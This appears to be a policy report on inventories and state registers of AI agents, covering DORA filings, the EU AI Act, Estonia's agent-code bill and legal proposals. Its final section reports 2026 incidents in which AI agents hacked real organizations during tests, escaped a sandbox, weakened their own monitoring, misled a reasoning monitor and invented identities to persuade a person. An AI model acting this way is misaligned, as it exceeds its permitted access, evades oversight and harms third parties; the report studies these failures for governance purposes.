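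### A register with automatic checks

Software could easily detect many of the blank fields in the federal inventory. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) provides a test of such automated checking. It requires financial firms to keep a register of all their contracts with outside technology service providers. Firms send the register to their national supervisor as a structured file, which software accepts or rejects.

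The European Supervisory Authorities, the three EU bodies that oversee banking, insurance and financial markets, ran a trial in 2024 with about 1,000 firms. Only 6.5% of the firms' registers passed all 116 data checks, and half of the rest failed fewer than five.

The pass rate was low partly because there were so many checks. If a register had a 2.3% chance of failing each check, independently of the others, its chance of passing all 116 would be 0.977^116, or about 7%. But about 85% of the failing registers would then have failed fewer than five checks, compared with half in the trial. Many firms must therefore have had more than a few isolated mistakes.

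Supervisors have since made the checks stricter. In February, Luxembourg's financial supervisor, the CSSF, announced in *DORA* (2026) that it would apply the existing checks to more fields, so it might reject a register it had accepted in 2025. According to the CSSF, only 40% of the firms required to file there had done so by March 16, two weeks before the deadline. This is weak evidence of non-compliance, because many firms probably file in the last few days.

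The 2026 collection also included a review of the registers' content. The Central Bank of Ireland's *Reporting Registers of Information* says the European Banking Authority added this step to deal with poor data in the files. The MFSA, Malta's supervisor, warned in *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554 on Digital Operational Resilience for the Financial Sector* (2026) that a firm might have to correct and resubmit its register by April 30 even if the system had marked it "Accepted". Supervisors evidently expected some registers to pass the first checks with incorrect data.

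For the invoice agent, a validator could reject an entry that has no owner or has a credential that expires before its issue date. Like the format check for agent bills of materials, it can't verify that a plausible payment limit is the one the bank applies. It also can't detect an agent that nobody has listed.

Strict checks could reduce coverage. GAO suggested that the IRS require key fields when somebody first submits an AI use, while IRS staff preferred to accept partial entries. In the simple incentive model described earlier, a longer form makes listing an agent more work, so more managers leave theirs out. A company could address both concerns by accepting a new entry with only a name, an owner and a list of credentials, then requiring the rest within 30 days.

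### Causes of failure, and which would affect agents

The failures in these inventories have different causes, and software can detect only some of them.

| Cause | Example | What an automatic check can do | Likely effect on agent inventories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-filing | SBA published nothing until March 2026 | Show which departments haven't filed, but not what a filed list omits | Similar |
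| Disputed definitions | One IRS entry for a model that three units used | Very little | Worse, because agents have copies and sub-agents |
| Classification that lowers the duty | 44 of 272 federal uses left the strictest class | Flag the change and demand a reason | Similar wherever low-risk agents skip a review |
| Stale or late entries | An IRS system listed after 31 months | Flag an old review date, but not an old fact | Worse, because agents change faster |
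| Lost identifiers | 704 entries without one in 2025 | Reject a missing or altered identifier | Easier to prevent |
| Exempt areas | 65 of 126 IRS uses withheld from the public | Nothing outside the scope of the list | Smaller for internal lists |
| AI inside a purchased service | ID.me's identity checks | Require an answer from the supplier, but not a true one | Similar or worse |

Disputes about definitions will probably be harder to settle for agents. The IRS and GAO couldn't agree on how many uses one model had, even though they could name the three units using it. With agents, a company must also decide whether to count running copies. If it gives each configuration one entry, as suggested earlier, it could add a line for each department that uses the agent. Each department could then record its own risks, which was GAO's main concern.

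Owners will also have a reason to choose the class that requires the least work. A company can limit this by basing the class on what the agent can access. For example, any agent that holds a bank key could automatically count as high-risk. This rule depends on accurate records of credentials, but a security team can check those against the bank's own list more easily than it can check an owner's opinion that an agent has no significant effect.

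A company can avoid the problem of overwritten federal entries by keeping each version of an entry with its dates. If the manufacturer raises the invoice agent's limit from €5,000 to €50,000 in June and replaces the old figure, somebody later investigating a €20,000 payment from May would see a limit that appears to allow it. With the earlier version, the investigator would see that the payment broke the limit in force at the time. Das and colleagues recommend that OMB keep such a history, give each use a permanent identifier, and make agencies explain every change of class. All of this should be easier for a company than for OMB, because the company's identity system can already give each agent a lasting name. The name may still change when a team rebuilds an agent on another platform, so the new entry should refer to the old one.

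A company's internal inventory doesn't need the exemptions that protect a public one, but some teams will still ask to stay off it. A legal department, for example, may not want colleagues to know that it has an agent reading documents for a secret merger. GAO suggested that the IRS's criminal investigators could put a brief, general entry on the main list and keep the details on a separate, restricted one. If a company did the same, its security team would at least know that the agent exists and whom to call.

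AI inside purchased services is the hardest to inventory, because the buyer may not know it is there. OMB now tells agencies to require suppliers, where appropriate, to disclose their use of AI. A company can put the same requirement in new contracts, but that won't cover the thousands it may have already signed. It would have to search those contracts or write to the suppliers, starting with suppliers that hold credentials to its systems.

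## Laws and proposals that would register agents with a public authority

A government could require everyone who runs an agent to enter it in a public register, whereas a company that wants its suppliers to disclose their AI has to ask them one at a time. Estonia's cabinet approved a bill in November 2026 that would create a register linked to agents, although at first it would cover only individuals and allow one agent per person. Most other laws on inventories and registers deal with models, contracts, risky uses or developers, so a company can comply with them without any of its agents appearing on an official list.

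### Keeping a list, showing it and registering with the state

A law can require an organization to keep a list of its AI systems for its own use. It can also require the organization to show that list to a supervisor, on request or by filing a copy. Or it can require someone to enter each system in a state-run register.

Suppose a regulator learns that a widely used invoice agent pays some bills twice. If companies only have to keep internal lists of their agents, the regulator has to guess which companies use this one and hope they check their lists. If it can demand the lists, it still has to know which companies to ask. With a state register of agents and the companies that use them, it could search for the product and contact every company listed as using it at once.

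The state's copy goes out of date, though. In the earlier example, an entry with five changeable fields changed about every 30 days. If the company files once a year, its filed entry will be entirely correct only about 8% of the time. A register that holds just the responsible company's name and contact details, which might change every five years, would be correct about 91% of the time but would give the regulator much less information.

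### What existing rules put on a list

The EU AI Act comes closest to creating a state register. Article 49 requires the provider of a high-risk system to register itself and the system in an EU database before putting the system on the market or into service. The duty covers uses listed in an annex to the Act, such as screening job applicants, deciding who receives welfare benefits and scoring people's credit. The European Commission runs the database, and most of it will be public. Police, migration and border authorities use a restricted section, while AI for critical infrastructure is registered nationally. The high-risk rules for these uses were due to start on August 2, 2026, but EU lawmakers have postponed them to December 2, 2027.

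Whether a system belongs in this database depends on its purpose, not on whether it is an agent. An agent that ranks job applicants belongs in it, but the manufacturer's invoice agent does not, even though it can move money.

The database also won't show everywhere an agent is running. Once a provider registers a recruitment agent, 500 private employers can use it without registering anything, because only public authorities and those acting for them must register their own use. A company that builds a recruitment agent for itself counts as the provider and must register it. Providers must also register systems they think qualify for an exception to the high-risk class, which should discourage some of the convenient reclassification that may have occurred in the US federal inventory.

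Bank supervisors rely mainly on internal lists. In the United Kingdom, the Prudential Regulation Authority expects banks that use their own models to calculate capital to keep a comprehensive inventory of models, which supervisors can examine. This expectation is set out in supervisory statement SS1/23 and has applied since May 2024. American guidance from 2011, SR 11-7, included a similar expectation, but in April 2026 the federal banking agencies replaced it with guidance that excludes generative and agentic AI.

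Even where the rules cover language models, a bank that runs 300 agents on one rented model could correctly list that one model in its model inventory but none of the agents. The EU's DORA register of technology contracts has a similar gap, because an agent that the bank built itself might appear only as a contract with the model's supplier.

Singapore's guidance deals with agents more directly. In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) consulted on AI risk guidelines under which financial firms would keep an inventory of their AI, including agents. In January 2026, the country's media and technology authority published a separate, voluntary framework for agentic AI, which recommends giving each agent its own identity and linking it to an accountable person or department. Neither document creates a state register of agents. The inventories of AI tools that the Australian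 supervisor expects firms to keep are also internal.

American state laws on frontier AI regulate the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires large developers to register with the state. Both laws target companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train very large models. A manufacturer that builds agents on another company's model isn't a frontier developer, however many agents it has.

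China has had a state register of algorithms since 2022. Companies whose recommendation services could influence public opinion must file the type of algorithm, a self-assessment and other details with the internet regulator within ten working days of launch. The regulator extended this duty to public generative AI services in 2023. The rules for generative AI exempt tools that a company doesn't offer to the public, so an internal invoice agent wouldn't normally need an entry.

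| Rule | Duty | What it lists | Would the invoice agent appear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | State register | High-risk systems, and public bodies' use of them | No, because paying bills isn't a listed use |
| DORA | Filing with a supervisor | Financial firms' technology contracts | No, and a bank's filing would show only the supplier |
| UK bank guidance | Internal list, open to supervisors | Models | No, though a bank might list the model behind a similar agent |
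| MAS's proposed guidelines | Internal list, open to supervisors | AI in financial firms | No, but a similar agent at a Singapore bank would |
| China's algorithm filing | State register | Certain algorithms in public services | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | State register | Large frontier developers | No |

### Estonia's agent code

Estonia's original plan was broader than the current bill. On June 17, 2026, Prime Minister Kristen Michal backed a proposal from the advisory board Eesti.ai to create "AI ID codes". According to the Government of Estonia's *Prime Minister Michal* (2026), these would let AI act for people, companies or organizations within clear limits that others could verify and audit. A user might allow an agent only to view data, prepare a document, draw up a payment or spend up to a certain amount.

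ComplexDiscovery's *Estonia aims to be first to give AI agents official digital IDs* explains that the IDs were meant to let software act for someone without getting all of that person's credentials, rights and data. When the invoice agent signs in as a clerk, it gets all of the clerk's access. Michal said it must be clear who is ultimately responsible for an agent's actions, but the announcement didn't explain who would pay for a mistake or when the codes would be available.

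Luukas Ilves, the government's former chief information officer, writes in a personal essay, *Built for Delegation* (2026), that the plan extends the systems Estonians already use to identify themselves and delegate authority, and gives agents no new rights or legal personhood. He was disputing the view that the plan grants legal rights to software. Bloomberg presented it that way in a headline, and a former minister wrote about the first official "non-human member of society".

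By October, the Ministry of Economic Affairs had a draft law and gave other government bodies 12 days to respond, according to *Министр экономики хочет ускорить принятие закона об ИИ-агентах, критики призывают к осторожности* (2026), an article in the Russian-language business newspaper Деловые ведомости. The draft would let people register an additional "agent code" to distinguish their own actions from an AI agent's. A shared register would link each code to a person, so that authorities could check whom an agent was acting for.

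The economy minister, Liina Vahtras, gave the example of agents that search for cheap flights and buy the tickets, which people may trust with their credit card details. If a traveler's agent included its code when booking a seat, the airline would know that software made the booking. If something went wrong, an authority could use the code to find the traveler.

The original draft of Estonia's plan allowed individuals and companies to register more than one agent each, but the ministry then narrowed it. Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026) reports that only individuals will be able to register at first, with one agent per person, and that the government will see how this works before going further.

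Cybernetica, an IT company that helped design Estonia's digital government, sent 11 pages of feedback on the draft, calling it incomplete, contradictory and poorly prepared. The company warned that adopting it as written could be dangerous and advised ministries not to approve it. No ministry approved it by the deadline. The State Chancellery was the only government body that approved the draft.

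Arne Ansper, a development manager at Cybernetica, argued that registering an agent doesn't make it secure. The agent would also need a strong way to prove its identity and sign documents, comparable to Estonia's ID card or the phone-based Mobile-ID and Smart-ID. Ansper warned that overall security could get worse if people gave broad authority to agents with weaker protection.

Vahtras replied that the codes wouldn't give agents identities, and would only help people distinguish themselves from machines acting in their name. This addresses the fear of legal personhood, but not Ansper's objection. An Estonian's personal code isn't secret, but nobody can sign a contract just by typing it, because signing requires keys on a card or phone. An agent code without such keys would be easy to copy. Someone could attach a stranger's code to a fraudulent booking, and the register would point to the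 wrong person.

The limit of one agent per person also causes difficulty when someone uses several. Suppose the traveler has one agent for flights, another for email and a third that compares phone plans. If the code belongs to one agent, the other two have none. If all three can use it, which fits the minister's reply better, the code identifies only "software acting for this traveler". The register would then count people who use agents, and an investigator would still have to find out which agent made the booking.

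A register that lists operators but not each of their agents could still be worthwhile. EU drone rules work in much the same way for ordinary low-risk flights. The operator registers once and puts the same number on every drone, so that anyone who finds a crashed drone can trace its owner. The register doesn't have to record how many drones the operator has.

For now, the Estonian scheme doesn't cover organizations' agents, so the manufacturer couldn't register its invoice agent. A clerk could perhaps register a personal agent and use it for the company's bills, but the register would then list the clerk as the person behind the payments, even though the money is the company's and the company decided to automate.

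Estonia's cabinet approved a bill on November 12 to create a code for AI agents. The bill would amend the Public Information Act to let people register such a code, according to Teige's *Estonia’s Code for AI* (2026). Supporters called the plan a bold step and critics called it a PR trick, Деловые ведомости reported the same day in *Правительство одобрило создание кода для ИИ-агентов, вызвавшее критику* (2026). Parliament has to pass the bill before it becomes law.

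Public services also need to be able to use an agent's code. *Reason Reserve / Aruait*, a page from Estonia's state IT authority (RIA), explains that the identity initiative covers how a person or business gives an agent authority. RIA's own project, Reason Reserve, covers how a public institution checks that authority, allows suitable actions and keeps them traceable. RIA's project seems more important for preventing harm, because a tax office gains little from knowing an agent's code if it can't check what the agent may do.

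### Proposals for identifiers, rewards and responsible owners

Legal scholars have come to the idea of registration through several lines of argument. Noam Kolt, in *Governing AI Agents* (2025), starts with the law and economics of human agents, such as employees and brokers. A person who delegates work usually knows less than the agent about how the work is going, and can't be sure the agent is loyal. The usual remedies are to reward good work, monitor the agent and punish breaches. Kolt argues that these may work badly for AI agents, which make decisions at great speed and scale and in ways that people can't easily interpret.

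Kolt proposes three principles for governing AI agents: inclusivity, visibility and liability. On visibility, Kolt draws on Chan and colleagues' proposals for identifiers, monitoring and logs. An identifier helps with the delegation problem only if it leads to a record that somebody maintains. The agent's developer, an industry body or the state could maintain that record, so the case for visibility doesn't by itself require a public register.

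Kevin Werbach, a legal scholar at the Wharton School, proposes tiered registration that rewards registrants with legal protection. The earlier incentive model shows why a reward might help. In that model, a manager faced a cost of €2,000 for listing an agent outside the official platform and an expected penalty of only €1,000 for hiding it. If registration also brought protection worth €1,500, its net cost would fall to €500, below the expected penalty, and the manager would register the agent without more searches or higher fines.

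American copyright law already offers legal protection in exchange for registration. An online service can avoid damages for material its users upload if, among other conditions, it registers a contact for complaints with the Copyright Office. It must renew the registration at least every three years or risk losing the protection. The service therefore has its own reason to keep its entry current, which federal agencies never had with the US government's AI inventory.

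The difficulty is deciding what protection to give. If registration capped the manufacturer's liability at €10,000 and its agent wrongly transferred €50,000 of a customer's money, the customer could lose €40,000. Protection would also appeal most to companies that expected their agents to cause harm. Tiers could help if agents with more power had to meet stricter conditions and a false entry cancelled the protection, so that companies wouldn't be rewarded just for filling in a form.

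Insurance is an older answer to the same problem. In *Liability for Distributed Artificial Intelligences* (1996), Curtis Karnow proposed a "Turing Registry", which would examine intelligent programs and certify them for a fee based on their risk. The registry would pay for damage involving a certified program, so the victim wouldn't have to work out who was at fault. This scheme would protect victims better than a cap on liability, but someone would have to estimate each agent's risk, which can change when a tool server adds a new tool.

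Other proposals focus on who is liable for the damage a registered machine causes. In a 2017 resolution, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider registering advanced robots and giving each a number linked to a compensation fund, so that anyone dealing with the robot could look up the fund and its limits. The resolution also suggested that the most autonomous robots might eventually become "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. The Commission didn't take up that idea.

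The alternative is to link each agent to a person or company that the law already recognizes. Chan, Wei and colleagues call this identity binding in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025). It is the safer choice for a register, because an agent has only the money somebody gives it, and an owner could use a separate "electronic person" to avoid paying. Estonia's bill takes this approach for individuals. For companies, linking an agent to an entry in the existing business register would be simple, though the manufacturer would still need its own inventory to find the employee who can stop the agent.

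### Whether a state register would help

The case for a register is strongest when an honest owner's agent causes trouble for a stranger. If an agent with a faulty prompt makes 4,000 hotel bookings overnight, the hotels may see only a cloud provider's network address. If the agent carried a registered code, an authority could identify the owner, who would probably also want it stopped quickly.

A register helps less with tracing when the parties already know each other. If the invoice agent pays a bill twice, the bank knows whose account the money left. A register also helps little against criminals, who have no reason to attach a genuine code. Its value for tracing therefore depends on how much harm agents cause by mistake when their owners are hard to find, and nobody seems to have measured this.

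Regulators could also use registration to find out which companies to talk to. UK regulators' letter of November 16, 2026, on personal agents discussed developers that had not engaged with them early. A regulator that relies on developers to come forward can miss those that don't, just as a security team that relies on staff to declare their agents can miss undeclared ones. But a register of developers would be enough to solve this problem, and it would be far smaller than a register of agents.

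Supervisors can also ask companies about their agents directly. US federal supervisors are asking banks whether they can track and audit their agents' decisions and how they would shut the agents down, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Kratt Nation paper puts the AI agent’s leash in the receiving system*. For companies that already have a supervisor, this may reveal more than an official register would, because a supervisor can make a bank demonstrate a shutdown, while a register entry can only list the person responsible for one.

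If the manufacturer's 300 agents each changed once a month and every update took 15 minutes, keeping the state's entries current would take 900 hours a year. The state could avoid most of this work by registering the operator once, as with drones, and letting the company record tools and permissions in its own inventory. It could require fuller entries only for agents whose access makes them dangerous, such as those that hold a bank key.

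Attackers might also use a public register to find agents that hold bank keys and target them with fraudulent invoices. Restricting access to the register wouldn't remove the risk. In 2021, a hacker downloaded more than 286,000 people's ID photos from an Estonian state database. This risk is another reason to keep permissions out of the central register.

However, a central record can also help people respond to a security flaw. In 2017, researchers found a weakness in the chips of about 750,000 Estonian ID cards. The state knew which cards were affected and suspended their certificates until the owners updated them. A register of agents could support a similar response only if it were linked to the agents' credentials. Suspending Estonia's proposed code would not reliably stop an agent without the strong authentication that Ansper asked for.

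Surveillance is a more serious worry for individuals than for companies. If an agent used the same identifier everywhere, a company or a government could combine records and see that one person's agent had contacted a clinic, a debt adviser and a political party. One remedy is to give each service a different code that only the registry can link to the person. Austria already does something similar for people, deriving a separate identifier for each area of government.

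Estonia's data tracker is another partial remedy. It lets people see which state bodies have looked at their data, and the justice minister says it has helped uncover several cases of misuse. The tracker is voluntary for agencies and covers 22 databases. A separate amendment to the Public Information Act would extend it to about 300, including those of the police and the internal security service, according to Daily Baltic's *Estonia moves to expand data tracker to 300 databases* (2026). If the tracker covered the agent register, people could find out who had looked up their code. But they would learn of surveillance only after the proceedings had ended, and the tracker wouldn't stop private companies from combining their own records.

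People may also trust a registered agent too much, because an official code could look like a safety certificate when it would show only that somebody had registered the agent. ComplexDiscovery reports that Estonia's data protection regulator has questioned what an entry in the register could prove. Even an authenticated code wouldn't show that a traveler had approved a particular flight, or that the agent had understood the request.

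Kratt Nation, a paper by an Estonian working group, argues that the systems that receive an agent's actions should enforce the limits on it, according to ComplexDiscovery. This would reduce reliance on the register entry. A bank would check the amount and the payee itself, much as the manufacturer's payment gateway does, and treat the agent's state code as one piece of information about the request. False assurance would then be less dangerous. The argument for a register would also be weaker, because the bank could apply the same limits to an agent that had a credential from the bank and no state code.

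Agents run from abroad are the hardest to cover. A developer can move an agent to a server in another country within minutes, and a national authority can't easily inspect or fine an owner it can't find. The EU AI Act addresses part of this problem by requiring providers outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it before they offer high-risk systems there. Estonia can also identify people who live elsewhere through its e-Residency program, which gives foreigners a state-backed digital identity. Neither approach reaches owners who want to stay hidden, because both rely on owners wanting access to a market or a service.

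Services could refuse agents that have no recognized code, wherever those agents run. A bank or a tax office could do this fairly easily because its users must already sign in. An open website would have more trouble because it would first have to tell agents from people. It would also turn away legitimate agents from every country that has no register.

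## Incidents in which the record of an agent was missing or wrong

In the best-documented AI agent incidents of 2026, the companies running the agents knew about them but were wrong about what the agents could reach or didn't notice what they had done. A search for unlisted agents would have found nothing new in these cases.

### Claude in a test that was open to the internet

Anthropic tests how well its Claude models can break into computers before releasing them. In a typical test, Claude must find a secret piece of text on another machine in a fictional company's network. In tests built by a contractor, Irregular, Claude was told in the prompt that it had no internet access, but it did, because the two companies had misunderstood each other about the setup. Neither company noticed until July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity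 evaluations* (2026).

Three models attacked real organizations. Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach its fictional target, found a real company with the same name online, and broke into that company's systems in four runs. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public index of Python software. Fifteen real systems ran the package within about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's infrastructure. An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped after identifying the company as real.

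Anthropic doesn't describe an inventory entry for these agents, but any entry based on what its staff believed would have listed them as having no internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recommends checking a test environment's isolation before every evaluation and stating the limit in prompts as an instruction ("You should not access the internet") instead of a fact. Only the check would have corrected the record, because an instruction, like the invoice agent's payment limit, doesn't change what an agent can do.

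Anthropic began its review on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed a break-in by its models. It examined 141,006 test runs, identified the three incidents by the next day, and contacted Irregular and the affected organizations on July 27. The two organizations it managed to reach hadn't noticed anything, although the earliest incident dated from April. Neither the July report nor the August follow-up mentions telling any authority.

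The July review missed a fourth incident. It covered runs in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet, but an automated search had missed a set of runs that also had access. Staff found these in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent evaluation organization. In one of them, from January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had attacked a real target. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first pass flagged. It found no other incident as serious. The wider search was the better test because it relied much less on assumptions about which environments had internet access.

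Anthropic also changed its view of the cause. In July it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. By September it had concluded that the models were reckless and their reasoning was biased toward believing the internet was simulated. When researchers replayed the Mythos 5 run with stronger hints that the systems were real, the model mostly continued, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A more accurate prompt might therefore not have prevented the incidents. Anthropic still believes they would not have happened if the environments had been sealed as intended.

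Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads a model's reasoning after a run, and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated, which was false. Anyone who checks an inventory by asking agents what they can reach also risks being misled by an agent's false beliefs.

By contrast, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, knew what the agents in one of its tests could reach, because it had deliberately given them internet access, but agents misused that access anyway. AAP reported that in 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions that the institute hadn't sanctioned, 17 by Anthropic's agent and two by OpenAI's. In the worst case, an agent wrote malicious code and invented online identities to persuade a person to approve it.

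### OpenAI's agent and the Medicare portal

Early on June 19, Australian time, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from one Australian government body, then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and messages that a minister released to parliament. The agent found a way to run commands on the portal's server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read program files and settings and retrieved some non-public data. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records.

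OpenAI was running the agent itself, on a model that only its staff used and that lacked the safeguards of its public products, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026). It's unclear what access OpenAI had on record for the agent. Services Australia, which runs the portal, could have known what its own reporting page allowed, even though it couldn't have listed another company's agent. It presumably believed the page only produced reports.

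News of the breach took 92 days to reach the Australian prime minister's office. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach. Its security team had documented it by August 12, after reviewing billions of old runs. OpenAI then waited another 29 days before emailing Services Australia, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff there first saw the email about 36 hours after it arrived and confirmed the flaw on September 15. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute found out nine days after the email arrived.

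Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) reports that OpenAI had wanted to finish its investigation and send a detailed account, but later said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologizes for the response and acknowledges that the company's models accessed other Australian government websites without authorization. Pearlman's *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary hearing in October that the company was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025 and would support mandatory reporting of breaches.

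OpenAI looked through those old runs only because of the earlier break-in that had also prompted Anthropic's review. In July, OpenAI's agents had used a previously unknown software flaw to escape an isolated test environment, then broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool had flagged suspicious activity on June 27, and that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several such warnings. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation, who said that OpenAI noticed the break-in only well after others had contained it and alerted the FBI.

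The Hugging Face case shows a limit of checking inventory entries against settings. Testing for an internet connection would have found one in the Claude environments, but might have found none in OpenAI's environment before the escape, because the agents created their own way out. An overseer would have needed to watch what the agents were doing. Even that can fail, since OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its agents had weakened their own monitoring, and discovery relies on monitoring logs.

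### Credentials in other companies' software

In October, the security startup Cathedral said its AI agents had found paths into Anthropic's sales, HR and IT systems in under 12 hours, and Anthropic confirmed limited access (Chowdhary, 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*). The agents exploited flaws in business software that Anthropic used, according to Tangermann (2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*).

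The data included meeting notes, details of pay and job offers, and Slack messages, but not model weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude. According to AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026), Anthropic said that its monitoring had caught some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it closed the access the same day. Abdullahi's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (2026) reports that the two companies disagree about how serious the intrusion was and whether Cathedral followed the rules for such research.

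Anthropic couldn't have listed Cathedral's agents in advance. A list of outside software with access to Anthropic's systems would have been more useful, but it's unclear whether Anthropic had one or whether it was accurate. It's also unclear when any authority learned of the intrusion.

Attackers had used a similar route on a much larger scale in August 2025, when they stole the tokens that Drift, Salesloft's sales chatbot, used to read its customers' records in Salesforce. Google's threat researchers found that the attackers used the tokens for at least ten days and may have reached more than 700 organizations. Most customers had presumably approved Drift themselves, so they knew about it, and an inventory entry that said "Drift can read our Salesforce records" would have been correct and would also have described the access the thieves gained. The stolen token didn't work at Okta, the identity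 company, because Okta accepted connections only from approved network addresses.

The clearest case of a wrong record about credentials began in October 2023, when intruders stole credentials from Okta's customer support system. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company and Okta customer, had thousands of credentials to replace. It missed one token and three service accounts because it wrongly believed they were unused. The token belonged to Moveworks, an AI assistant for office staff, and gave remote access to the system that held Cloudflare's internal wiki and bug reports. In November, attackers used the missed credentials to read both, along with some source code. Cloudflare detected them on November 23, nine days after they began exploring its systems.

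A company could easily make a mistake like Cloudflare's when it retires an agent. If somebody marks the old invoice agent as "retired" in the inventory but leaves its bank key active, people are less likely to check the key again. Having no entry might even be safer, because a search of the bank's live credentials would then turn up a key that nobody could explain.

### Comparing the cases

| Incident | Did the operator know of the agent or software? | Was the record of its access true? | Who noticed first? | When did others learn of it? |
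|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude tests | Yes | No, staff thought the tests were offline | Anthropic | Victims of the April attacks, after about three months, and of the January attack, after more than six; authorities not mentioned |
| Medicare portal | Yes | Unclear | OpenAI | Services Australia was emailed after 83 days |
| Hugging Face | Yes | Probably, until the agents escaped | Others, before OpenAI | The FBI knew before OpenAI noticed |
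| Anthropic's business systems | Unclear | Unclear | Anthropic, at least in part | Unclear for authorities |
| Drift tokens | Mostly, it seems | Probably | Unclear | Cloudflare, about two weeks after the thefts began |
| Cloudflare's old credentials | Yes, but thought they were unused | No | Cloudflare | The public, ten weeks after detection |

No unlisted agents appear in this table, but that doesn't mean they cause little harm. Anthropic and OpenAI could search millions of stored transcripts because they were running the agents themselves. AI developers are also under unusual public pressure to explain such incidents. A company that doesn't know about an agent has no transcripts to search, and if the agent uses a clerk's account, an investigator may blame the clerk.

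AI companies don't always disclose incidents involving their agents voluntarily. OpenAI confirmed that a swarm of its agents had taken over a German wiki site only after Reuters reported it, according to Nolan (2026). *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that because reporting is voluntary, public incident databases usually lack sensitive details, such as an agent's reasoning, that would help to identify the cause. An inventory error could easily be among the missing details.

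Case reports also can't show how often records are wrong. In Anthropic's July review, six of 141,006 runs led to a break-in, or about one in 23,500. After the wider search, the count was seven in 481 million, or about one in 69 million. The rate fell almost 3,000-fold because Anthropic added hundreds of millions of transcripts, many from tests that had nothing to do with hacking. Neither rate measures how often records were wrong. If Claude had an open connection in a test but never used it, the record was still wrong, but there was no incident to count.

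These reports can show how a record fails and whether a complete list would have helped. A list of every Claude agent would not have prevented the test incidents, since Anthropic already knew about the agents. But a complete list of test environments with working internet access could have revealed the mistake before any attack, and would have led the July review to the fourth incident. OpenAI could have listed every agent it ran and still not known about the Medicare breach. If the list had also named someone responsible for warning outsiders, the 29-day delay might have been shorter.

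A list of connected software and its permissions would have helped Drift's customers work out what the thieves could have read, but it wouldn't have stopped the theft. Cloudflare is the only company here that an accurate list would clearly have protected from the attack it suffered. A list of its live credentials, checked against recent use, would have included the four that it failed to replace.
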